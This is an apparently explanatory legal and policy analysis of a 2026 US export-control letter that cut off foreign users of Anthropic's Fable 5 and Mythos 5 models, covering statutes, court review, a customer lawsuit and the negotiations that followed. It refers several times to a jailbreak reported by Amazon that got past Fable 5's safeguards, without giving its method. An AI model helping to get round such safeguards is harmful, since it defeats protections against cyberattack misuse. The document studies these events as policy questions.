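The 2014 question to BIS was partly about foreign governments using encryption software already on the control list. BIS still found no export, so listing an item does not make using it remotely an export. The Harvard essay raises the possibility that the department could have avoided the export problem by listing the models. Under BIS's 2014 reasoning, listing them would have settled which item was controlled, but would not have made using them remotely an export.

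Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* criticised the 2014 opinion as too literal, because someone abroad who runs Photoshop on a US server uses it just as if it were on their own computer, apart from a slight delay. The objection to the policy is fair, since a control meant to deny an adversary a capability achieves little if the adversary can rent it. But this is a reason to change the rules, and BIS had kept to the literal reading for years.

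The 2009 opinion concerned customers who ran their own programs on a provider's machines, and the provider could not see what they ran. Anthropic supplies the model and can see the requests. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could bring different obligations. None of the opinions deals with a system that writes new answers for each user. They would be persuasive in court but probably not decisive. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on them widely and that all three were still on BIS's website at the end of June.

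The government could also argue that BIS has more authority than it has used. According to the introduction to this part of the EAR, the part sets out how far BIS has exercised its authority, which may be less than Congress granted. That argument would help BIS defend a new rule on remote use, but it would be less help in defending a letter that required licences for exports, reexports and transfers, because the EAR already define those words.

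### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the letter, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the Commerce Department almost exactly the power it claimed in the letter. The *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to ECRA as a separate category alongside exports, reexports and transfers within a country. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item in a different location. Before controlling such access, the Commerce secretary would have to determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

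The definition fits the Toronto engineer well. It doesn't require the user to be abroad, so it would also fit a French student in Boston whose prompts go to a server in another state. The department would still have to show that the model was an item under its jurisdiction.

The vote on January 12 was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Representative Lawler of New York, said that physical export controls as written "do not apply to remote access of items". Representative Amo of Rhode Island said more cautiously that the laws "do not explicitly cover" it. Members mostly had in mind Chinese companies renting advanced chips, but Representative Baumgartner of Washington also mentioned access to "tools designed for offensive cyber operations", which is close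 to how officials later described Mythos.

One chamber's opinion in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have. Still, these members wanted stricter controls, so they had no reason to play down BIS's existing authority. Two weeks after the letter, two House members introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, and again described rented computing power as a gap in export controls, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

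The Treasury Department already restricts some cloud-based services to Russia under a sanctions law that covers a wider range of transactions than ECRA. According to the Harvard essay, Commerce probably can't apply Treasury's reading to export rules, which depend on a different statute and on the word "release".

### Distillation as a form of release

The government has not published its legal argument, so outside lawyers have had to guess. The Harvard essay predicts that Commerce will rely on distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. If those answers are enough to reproduce much of what Fable 5 can do, giving someone access might amount to releasing the model. Anthropic would find it awkward to dismiss this danger, because it has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' abilities in this way.

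The essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code. Engineers can work backwards from object code to source code, though it is difficult and inefficient, and the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make handing over object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make answering a question one.

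This comparison works for foreign persons inside the US but not for the Toronto engineer, because the exclusion covers only deemed exports, and sending object code to Canada is an actual export. A better answer for the engineer is that distillation doesn't transmit Anthropic's weights. It trains a separate model, with its own weights, to behave like Fable 5. That may be just as dangerous, but the EAR regulate items, and it isn't clear that an ability counts as an item.

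Even if a court accepted it, the distillation argument would support a much narrower control. Copying a model this way takes a great many questions, so the government could have required a licence for very heavy use or for suspected AI developers. A Canadian who asks for help with a few bugs learns almost nothing about how Fable 5 works.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for the release. BIS wrote in 2016 that the person who uses a password to take technology from a database causes its release, rather than the person who stored it there. By analogy, a developer who distils a model would be the one releasing the technology. The analogy is imperfect because Anthropic's servers generate and send every answer.

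### Outputs as controlled technology

Rozenshtein's theory rests on the model's answers rather than its weights. The EAR control information needed to develop or use certain other items, including equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks. If Fable 5 tells the Toronto engineer how to build such software, the answer itself may be controlled technology. Anthropic has transmitted that answer, in the ordinary sense of the word, from a US server to Canada.

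This is the government's best argument, and BIS's earlier opinions don't rule it out. In 2014 the bureau wrote that there "may be export of technology" when people use software remotely, even though there is no export of software. In 2009 it wrote that non-public instructions or consulting services on how to use rented computers would be subject to the EAR. An American consultant who emailed attack instructions to Toronto might need a licence, and it would be strange if the same text were exempt because a model had written it.

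But the theory covers only some answers. If the engineer asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract, no controlled technology crosses the border. Published information is outside the EAR, so an explanation of a publicly known flaw would usually not count either. Mayer Brown also points out that the EAR cover information "required" for a controlled item, while ECRA uses "necessary". The EAR define "required" narrowly, as the part of the technology peculiarly responsible for the controlled feature.

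The theory fits Mythos 5 better than Fable 5, because Fable 5's classifiers normally sent requests for help with exploits to Opus 4.8, which the letter did not cover.

Lutnick's letter does not seem to rest on this theory. According to the Harvard essay, the letter never mentioned individual outputs or identified the controlled items they might help someone develop. The essay adds that a user has at most potential access to answers a model has not yet written, which BIS does not count as a release. Mayer Brown, however, thinks BIS may have been targeting the models' offensive outputs without claiming jurisdiction over AI models generally.

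Rozenshtein himself does not think the theory automatically justifies cutting off every foreign user. The government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, so that only a complete cutoff would work. The legal case would therefore depend on how serious Amazon's jailbreak was. Even if the government won that argument, it would be requiring a licence for every conversation because a few might contain an export.

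### Where the readings differ

The table shows when each user would need a licence. The last two columns assume that a court accepts the theory and that BIS has validly required a licence for the item.

| User | June 12 letter | Older reading | Distillation theory | Output theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No | No | No | No |
| Permanent resident in Texas | No | No | No | No |
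| Canadian engineer in Toronto | Yes | No | Yes | Only for answers containing controlled technology |
| French researcher handling weights | Yes | Yes, once BIS requires it | Yes | Yes for the weights, and for answers containing controlled technology |

The disagreement is about people like the Toronto engineer, and about foreign persons in the US who use the model without handling its weights. These two groups include nearly all the users the letter was meant to cut off. Under the older reading, Anthropic could have kept serving all of them and applied for licences only for employees who worked with the weights.

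The older reading is more convincing for ordinary use. It follows the definitions in the EAR and BIS's explanations of them, while the distillation theory requires a new meaning of "release". The output theory is plausible, but it supports requiring a licence only for certain answers, which is far less than the letter required. If the department's broader reading were right, it would affect many companies besides Anthropic. Mayer Brown warns that any AI product sold over the internet could face similar treatment, especially tools that find software flaws.

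### What has happened since June

BIS has since regulated one kind of remote access, the remote use of advanced chips and servers. The controls, announced in the November 15 press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), were meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip sales. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported that the rule closed a loophole for Chinese companies.

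According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on November 19. It requires a licence for advanced computing items used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS was therefore regulating chips based on a data centre's customers. In its announcement, BIS does not mention access to AI models or say whether sending a prompt is an export.

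The government can cite the rule as a case where BIS acted on remote access without waiting for the Senate. Critics can reply that BIS published a rule with defined targets and, as it has traditionally done, attached the control to physical items. That approach would be hard to apply to Fable 5, because Anthropic can serve a customer in Toronto without shipping anything.

Congress has not settled the question either. The Remote Access Security Act was still in the Senate Banking Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

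Legion LegalTech's lawsuit raised the question because the company's software developers in Canada are in the same position as the Toronto engineer. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside and planned to seek an order blocking it in the meantime. The company argues in its complaint that the government exceeded its powers under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

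No ruling in the case is known. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the court no longer needed to decide urgently, and the government could then argue that there was nothing left to decide.

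## Whether the cited provisions and procedure support the order

Even if letting someone use Fable 5 counts as an export, Lutnick needed a provision that allowed him to require a licence for it. Neither of the two he cited fits a worldwide requirement well. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR concerns the military intelligence services of certain countries. Section 4817 of ECRA concerns technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several departments. But Congress has limited court review of export controls so much that a judge might well have let the order stand.

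### The military-intelligence rule

BIS created these licence requirements in January 2021, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*. The current text is in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Under paragraph (a), exporters need a licence if they know that an item is meant for military intelligence in a listed country. Paragraph (b), which Lutnick cited, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military intelligence in one of those countries. BIS doesn't have to identify a particular buyer.

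The listed countries include China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela. The section also names specific agencies, such as Russia's GRU, in ten countries. Only the intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of a country's armed services or national guard count as military-intelligence users. Civilian spy agencies come under a different section. Outside the listed countries, only the agencies named in the section count, so an ordinary Canadian or German customer is never itself a military-intelligence user.

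The definition of a military-intelligence use is also narrow. It covers activities such as developing, operating or repairing items on certain US military control lists in support of one of these agencies. A GRU officer's use of Fable 5 to look for flaws in a web browser might not qualify. Commerce would have a stronger argument based on the user, because BIS can require a licence for exports to the GRU regardless of their intended use. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

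Commerce's best answer is that the section covers the risk of "diversion" as well as direct use, and covers the agencies "wherever located". BIS can therefore restrict a sale to a harmless buyer who might pass the item on. Diversion is easy with an online model, since a GRU officer could open an account through a front company in Toronto or borrow one from a customer in Berlin. Anthropic's explanation for the shutdown also helps the government, because a company that can't tell its users' nationality will struggle to show that none of them works for Russian military intelligence.

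This answer supports a broad control, but probably not the one Lutnick imposed. The same officer could just as easily borrow the account of an American in Ohio, whom the letter left free to use both models. Diversion is also a poor reason to cut off Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the company knows by name. If an Indian engineer's use of Fable 5 in San Francisco is a deemed export, it is an export to India, which is not on the list, so BIS would need some reason to think the engineer might pass the access on. If the bare possibility is enough, BIS could use this section to control almost any online service for every foreign customer, despite the list of countries.

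The licensing procedure shows how far Lutnick stretched the section. BIS reviews applications under the section with a presumption of denial, and applicants must describe everything they know about the military-intelligence use or user. Both rules make sense for a sale that might reach the GRU. A hospital in Toronto would have no such use or user to describe, but BIS would still apply the presumption of denial.

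### The emerging-technology provision

Section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code fits the form of the June 12 letter much better. It directs the Commerce secretary to control certain emerging and foundational technologies, and it lists interim controls as one method, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". That describes an is-informed letter, so Congress expected Commerce to use private notices for this purpose.

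The difficulty is that the power covers only "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, the president leads a regular process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to identify technologies essential to national security. They have to draw on both public and classified information, and to consider three things:

- how far other countries have developed the technology;
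- how export controls might affect its development in the US;
- how well controls would limit its spread abroad.

The process must also include a public comment period. These steps would have brought out much of what Anthropic and the government were arguing about. For instance, Anthropic said the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the flaws in Amazon's report, which bears directly on what a US export control could achieve.

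The four House members who wrote to Lutnick raised a good question when they asked whether he had followed "the interagency and public notice process required by" section 4817(b)(2)(B), but they cited the wrong paragraph. Paragraph (b)(2)(B) only requires the secretary to take account of existing lists of restricted countries and of the technology's likely uses and users. The process they meant is in subsection (a), and paragraph (b)(2)(A) separately provides for coordination with other departments on how strict a control should be.

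Whether these steps apply to an interim control depends on the grammar of the sentence in (b)(1). On its most natural reading, an interim control is one way of controlling a technology that the government has already identified. Commerce can reply that an interim power is useless in an emergency if the government must first wait for public comments. That reply has some force, but interim controls still have a purpose on this stricter reading. Once the government has identified a technology, BIS may need months to write a detailed rule, and a letter can stop exports in the meantime.

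The stricter reading is better because nothing in section 4817 exempts interim controls from the identification requirement. Lutnick could have met that requirement if an earlier process had identified models like Mythos 5, or a wider category that included them, but no published account of his letter mentions such a process. Kessler testified that the letter had gone through no interagency review and needed none, a position that is easier to defend under section 744.22(b) than under section 4817. Officials from several departments did discuss the matter on June 12, and Commerce might call that coordination on the strictness of the control, but the discussion was not a process with public comment.

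The order's worldwide reach is less of a problem under section 4817. Congress required licences for, at a minimum, countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, so the secretary can require them for other countries too. Commerce need not require licences for ordinary sales of a finished product that a company generally makes available to its customers. That describes Fable 5 fairly well, but Commerce may still require a licence for such sales.

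Other provisions of ECRA gave Commerce broader powers. They let the secretary set up processes to inform people individually that they need an export licence, and take any other necessary action "not otherwise prohibited by law". Neither power depends on a list of countries or on identifying a technology first. Mayer Brown counts only the two narrower provisions as the letter's substantive grounds, but the government would probably have relied on the broader ones in court.

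### How much a court could review

People who think a federal agency has broken the law usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside decisions that are unlawful or badly reasoned. But the U.S. Code exempts actions under ECRA from the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review, with two exceptions that would not have helped here. A challenger has to argue instead that the agency acted ultra vires, meaning beyond its legal powers.

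That is very hard to prove. Katsas (2022), writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, repeated an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". Commerce had put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, because of forced labour in Xinjiang. The company argued that the part of ECRA that creates the list covers threats such as weapons and terrorism but not human-rights abuses. The court replied that the secretary's power to take other necessary actions covered the listing. To win, the company had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. An ordinary misreading of the law was not enough.

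The same court rejected a challenge by the delivery company FedEx that month. It did so partly in deference to the executive on national security, according to Justia's summary of *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022).

These decisions would have badly weakened the case against the June 12 letter. Section 744.22 is Commerce's own regulation, and Katsas doubted that an agency acts ultra vires when it breaks its own rules. A judge could have agreed that Lutnick had misused the section and still left the letter in force. The argument from section 4817 is stronger because Congress wrote the limit. But the identification requirement restricts only one of Commerce's powers, and Commerce could have relied on its broader powers, using the argument that succeeded in the Xinjiang case.

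Citing the Remote Access Security Act would not have helped a challenge to the order much either. The Xinjiang company argued that a pending bill to add human-rights abuses to the statute suggested Commerce did not already have the power to act on them, and the court gave that argument no weight.

In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Moloney (2025) considers this a particular concern for BIS, which relies heavily on broad terms such as "national security". The change would probably have made little difference here, because the D.C. Circuit treats ultra vires claims as harder to win than claims under Chevron were, and its deference on national security is separate from Chevron.

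### Published software and free speech

The exclusion for published software in section 734.7 gives Fable 5 little protection, but it would give much more to a model whose weights anyone can download and share. A company that published the weights of an equally capable model could therefore have a stronger defence, even though nobody could take the weights back.

A more promising objection comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency but exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. The Harvard Law Review essay says the EAR lack this limit, but it overlooks section 4817, which says that the secretary "may not control" under that subsection any technology covered by IEEPA's exemptions. Lutnick cited section 4817, which brought the exemption into the dispute.

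This is also the closest section 4817 comes to the explicit prohibition that the D.C. Circuit requires. But it is far from clear that Fable 5 is informational material. Its answers fit that category better than the model itself does, since a written summary of a contract is much like any other document. A customer who has Fable 5 work through a long programming task is buying something closer to a service. Even if a court had accepted the argument, the prohibition applies only to controls under section 4817(b), so Commerce could have relied on section 744.22 instead.

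A First Amendment claim would have avoided some of these obstacles, because ECRA's exemption is from the APA and courts can generally still hear constitutional claims. Anthropic or a customer could have argued that the government was requiring permission before people could exchange information. The government would have replied that it was restricting a dangerous capability, regardless of what anyone wrote or read, and that foreigners abroad have little claim to First Amendment protection.

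The breadth of the order would have counted against the government, because the letter stopped a French student in Boston from asking Fable 5 for a poem as well as for an exploit. This is a serious argument, but it would not clearly succeed, because judges usually give national security a lot of weight. A claim that the government was punishing Anthropic for its opinions would need separate evidence about officials' motives. The California court accepted such a claim about the Pentagon's actions, but it was not ruling on the June 12 letter.

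### The routes Commerce did not take

Commerce could have added the models to its public control list, with a technical description of what it was controlling. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category on that list, once BIS has worked out which technical features concern it. Other developers would then know which features were controlled. ECRA actions are exempt from the APA's rulemaking requirements, so those requirements would not have delayed the listing. BIS's November rule on remote access to chips took effect four days after the announcement.

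Writing the description would have been harder. Officials had about a day, and a general threshold would have forced them to decide whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was above it. A letter to one company avoided that question. Listing the models would also have left open whether using them remotely was an export.

The AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden-era control on model weights, would not have applied to Anthropic's customers even if it had been revived. Reviving it would also have been embarrassing, because BIS had said when announcing its rescission that the rule "stifled American innovation."

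IEEPA reaches further than export law in some ways, since it covers dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Harvard Law Review essay considers whether the administration could have used Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency order on foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American communications technology. The essay finds that order a poor fit because it was aimed at imports and calls for agencies to determine which countries or persons are adversaries. Trump could have declared a new emergency instead, but he would still have faced the exemption for informational materials. The essay concludes that IEEPA was "even shakier" than the EAR, but the gap is smaller than that suggests, because section 4817 contains the same exemption.

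### The House members' questions

Democratic Representatives Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick a letter from Liccardo's office on June 18 with twelve questions on four subjects.

| Subject | What the members asked |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | Which provisions Commerce relied on, whether it followed the required process, and whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters |
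| Evidence | What supported the military-intelligence finding, who tested the models, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability |
| Contact with Anthropic | When officials first raised their concerns, whether they asked for a voluntary pause or repair, and how long they waited before sending the letter |
| Restoring access | What criteria applied to withdrawing the requirement or granting a licence, how long it would take, and who would decide |

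The members wanted a response by June 26 and offered to hold a classified discussion if necessary. No public reply from Commerce is known.

Kessler's testimony in July answered a little of this, but he gave no test results. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, which made the questions about restoring access less urgent. The questions about legal authority and evidence remain as urgent as before, since Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer.

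### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that uses Anthropic's models to make drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, went to court on June 23. Its development team includes Canadians working in Canada. According to The Next Web, Legion told the federal district court in Washington that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not win back ground lost to competitors during a suspension. Anthropic was not a party. When asked about the case, it pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working with it to resolve the matter.

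MLex reported that Legion claimed in its complaint a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model "integral to building and operating its platform". Legion argued that the government had gone beyond ECRA, IEEPA and the APA. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Legion also raised the argument about informational materials.

The Canadian developers were important to the case because the letter applied to them directly. The government could have blamed Anthropic for the American employees' loss, since the letter did not forbid them to use Fable 5, but the developers in Canada would have needed a licence even if Anthropic had been able to screen its users.

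Legion planned to ask for an immediate order blocking the directive, but it would probably have lost. ECRA bars the APA claim, and the trial court would have had to follow the D.C. Circuit's decisions on ultra vires claims. Legion's claim of irreparable harm was also doubtful. Losing a better model may well have put the company at a disadvantage, but it had had access to Fable 5 for at most three days and could still use Claude Opus 4.8.

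The court never had to decide the case because Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

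## Anthropic's response and the return of the models

Anthropic obeyed the June 12 letter within hours and publicly objected to it the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) apologised to customers, called the order a "misunderstanding", and said the company was working to restore access as soon as possible. If officials had simply misread a technical report, evidence might be enough to change their minds. Anthropic spent the next two and a half weeks trying to persuade them with it, and changed its negotiators and its tone during that time.

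### No known licence application or lawsuit

Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic the formal option of applying for a licence, but no published account describes the company doing so. News Times reports only that Anthropic representatives held virtual meetings with officials after the shutdown.

Applying for an export licence would have done little for Fable 5, because case-by-case licensing suits shipments of chips better than a chatbot open to anyone with a credit card. BIS also has a presumption of denial under the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited. Applying might also have implied that Anthropic accepted that using a model over the internet is an export. A licence for its own foreign employees would have been more practical, since Anthropic knew who they were, but there is no report that it sought one.

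There is no report that Anthropic prepared a lawsuit over the order, and it never publicly threatened one, though its lawyers very probably studied the question in private. Its customer Legion LegalTech filed the only known case. In March, by contrast, Anthropic had sued the Pentagon five days after receiving the formal supply-chain-risk letter.

A lawsuit was less attractive this time. Courts have little power to review export controls, so Anthropic would probably have lost. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the company had also filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier. A second legal fight with the government would have alarmed investors. Most importantly, a deal looked possible. The Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to give up two restrictions that the company considered matters of principle, whereas Commerce wanted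 a safer Fable 5, which Anthropic could try to provide.

By June 19, Anthropic's public tone had changed. A week after accusing the government of acting without a proper process, it told Axios (2026) that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter.

### The argument about process

On June 12, Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. It said the power should come from a statute, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that standard.

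Amodei had set out the company's position two days earlier in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests were no longer enough, and that the government should regulate AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He proposed that the most capable models be required to pass tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model did badly, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei wanted that power limited to the four risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

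Anthropic (2026) gave the details in its Advanced AI Framework, legislative proposals published alongside the essay. The rules would apply to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if a company had not published the required reports, or if its outside evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could do the same if an assessment found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards working. In extreme cases, it could also seek limits on a model already on the market.

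The framework includes several ways to stop an agency from abusing these powers, none of which appeared in the June 12 letter. Anthropic offers them as options from which lawmakers could choose.

| | Anthropic's framework | The June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer, or eventually a government agency | Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, with a reported check by the NSA |
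| Grounds for acting | Only the listed violations | A risk of diversion to military intelligence, with no facts given |
| How the restriction takes effect | The agency asks a court to impose it | The company receives a letter |
| Other developers | The same standards for equally capable models | One company named |
| Appeal | Fast review by a court | Very limited court review |

The framework still allows for fast action. It suggests that when a catastrophe is imminent, an agency could impose temporary restrictions that lapse unless a court upholds them. A government that sincerely believed Fable 5 had become a cyber weapon could have used such a power on a Friday afternoon. It would then have had to defend its evidence before a judge, and if Anthropic is right about Amazon's results, it would have struggled to show a catastrophic risk.

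One optional safeguard in Anthropic's proposal would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If Congress adopted it, officials who learned of a jailbreak two days after a launch would have to wait for the developer or an evaluator to find the model dangerous. The NSA's check would not have been enough. The safeguard would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but it is a weakness in cases like this one because the government's response would depend heavily on how quickly evaluators could work.

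### The reply that Anthropic had asked for this

Critics had little sympathy for Anthropic, which had called for government intervention on Wednesday and objected to it on Friday. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an administration official told Politico that Anthropic couldn't tell everyone its product "might destroy the world" and then expect the government to stay out of it. David Sacks also accused the company of hypocrisy. In remarks quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026), he said that Anthropic had always insisted safety came first, but stopped insisting on it when safety meant taking its own product off the market.

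Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), published on the day of the essay, predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Sacks had already been saying for months that the company was frightening people to capture its regulators.

The official has a point about expectations. Anthropic had spent two months saying publicly that Mythos could break into almost anything, so it couldn't be surprised that officials took a reported hole in Fable 5's safeguards seriously. It had also released Fable 5 a day before publishing an essay in favor of mandatory outside testing for such models. Government and private testers had examined Fable 5, but nobody had the authority to fail it.

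The reply is a weak answer to Anthropic's argument about process, though. Someone who wants police to get a warrant before a search has not agreed to a search without one. Rozenshtein drew a similar distinction three days after the order, writing that a "standardless export letter" based on disputed facts was presumably not what Amodei had in mind. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually wary of new regulation, also criticised the lack of a reasoned and transparent process and thought the episode strengthened the case for Congress to pass a law on AI governance.

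Sacks's charge seems unfair because the available evidence suggests that Amazon's technique unlocked only work that cheaper models would do anyway, rather than something close to Mythos 5.

Kahn thinks that Anthropic was probably right on the technical question but politically unwise to refuse to withdraw the model voluntarily. A pause of a few days, which Anthropic could have announced itself, might have prevented the letter. But it might also have taught officials that they could remove any model with a phone call, and Anthropic could not have known how long officials would want the pause to last.

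### The first week of talks

The talks began by video, and a source close to Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that the company had met remotely with officials every day since the officials first raised the jailbreak. Axios' *Anthropic flies staff to D.C. to clean up White House fight* (2026) reported on Sunday, June 14, that Anthropic was also sending people to Washington.

According to Kahn, the team included Nicholas Carlini, one of the company's leading cybersecurity researchers; Logan Graham, who evaluates its models for dangerous abilities; and Dave Orr, the head of safeguards. They were the right people to send if the dispute was a misunderstanding, because they could explain to government specialists in detail what Amazon's technique had and hadn't unlocked.

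On Monday, June 15, Anthropic and the Trump administration held a working-level meeting at the Commerce Department. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, attended, according to a source quoted in a Reuters report carried by Dawn. His presence suggests the White House was taking the technical case seriously, since he had also been on the calls with Amodei before the letter. The day ended with the controls still in place and no clear path to lifting them, according to Wired reporting relayed in The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*.

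One meeting was unlikely to settle the dispute. Officials had already committed themselves publicly, and withdrawing the order after a weekend would have meant admitting that they had shut down a major product by mistake. They may also have wanted more than an explanation of why Fable 5 was already safe. US officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with the government's security concerns, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz. Meeting that condition required changing the model or the company's conduct.

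### Amodei at the G7

The next contact took place at the G7 summit in Evian, France. On June 17, President Emmanuel Macron brought leaders together with technology executives including Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that they discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, and that Macron had gone over the options with Amodei. According to Axios, Lutnick was also leading meetings on the sidelines of the summit to discuss restoring access with the allies he had cut off less than a week earlier.

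Trump's opinion of Amodei improved. When Axios asked whether he saw Anthropic or its chief executive as a threat to national security, he answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." He called Amodei "nice" and "smart" and said he had "responded very responsibly".

Trump's praise is hard to reconcile with his own officials' account of June 12. He said that Amodei had responded "very quickly", but they had told reporters that Amodei was hard to reach and then refused to cooperate. Trump may have meant the shutdown after the letter, which took only a few hours. He attributed the quick response to the "tremendous liability" and added that people go to prison for such things, so he evidently saw it as the result of a threat.

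Trump did not rule out using the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon had threatened to use against Anthropic in February, but he said he wasn't sure he would need it. He also said he did not want to shut the company down, because the US was beating China in AI "by a lot".

By then the two sides were reportedly working on standards for evaluating jailbreaks. This was a sensible subject, because officials and Anthropic had disagreed about how serious the same bypass was and had no accepted scale for judging it. A common standard would also let both sides save face by attributing the dispute to a gap in the rules. Anthropic later published a draft scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners, including the company that had reported the jailbreak.

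### Tom Brown takes over

Amodei had argued Anthropic's case in the calls on June 12, and Lutnick had addressed the letter to him. By the end of the month, Tom Brown was leading the negotiations. Brown co-founded Anthropic and, as chief compute officer, is responsible for securing its computing capacity. Kahn reports that Brown shared the role of negotiator with Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy and a former career diplomat who served on the National Security Council in Trump's first term.

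Neither of them had Amodei's history with the administration. In a leaked March message to staff, he had said that officials disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or offered him "dictator-style praise". He later apologised for the tone. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that Amodei took a "hands-off role" and that this reduced friction. Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials in the days before the June 26 letter.

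It is unclear exactly when the change happened. Amodei was still meeting heads of government on June 17. Brown dealt with Commerce and the White House, and continued to do so well after the crisis. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), published in September, describes Brown beside the commerce secretary at a meeting of G20 ministers, praising a post by Trump about data centres. Axios credits him with repairing the relationship through several conversations with Lutnick and Cairncross.

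Several accounts suggest that changing the negotiator helped get the controls lifted. The change could not have made Fable 5 safer, so if those accounts are right, part of the dispute was about how Anthropic's leaders dealt with officials. That is some evidence against the company's first theory. Carlini and his colleagues had the technical facts with them on June 15, but those facts alone did not end the controls.

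### The June 26 letter

Two weeks after the shutdown, Lutnick partly reversed it. In a letter to Brown on June 26, he removed the licence requirement for some users of Mythos 5 and wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Semafor first reported the letter that evening.

The exemption covered three groups:

- organisations named in an attachment, Annex A;
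- the foreign employees of those organisations;
- Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Annex A listed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) cites a source who told Reuters that many were Fortune 500 companies. Anthropic described the listed institutions as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". About 200 organisations had access to Mythos earlier in June, roughly twice as many as were on the list. Partners outside the US were still waiting. The administration did not say which organisations it had approved or how it had vetted them.

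Legally, Annex A only let the foreign staff and overseas offices of listed organisations use Mythos 5. The June 12 letter had never required a licence for an American in the US to use the model, so an unlisted American hospital whose staff were all citizens could lawfully have used it both before and after June 26. But Anthropic restored access only for what it called "the approved set", and everyone, including the company, treated Annex A as the list of customers allowed to have the model. The White House, which in April could only object to Anthropic's customer list, was in effect writing it by late June.

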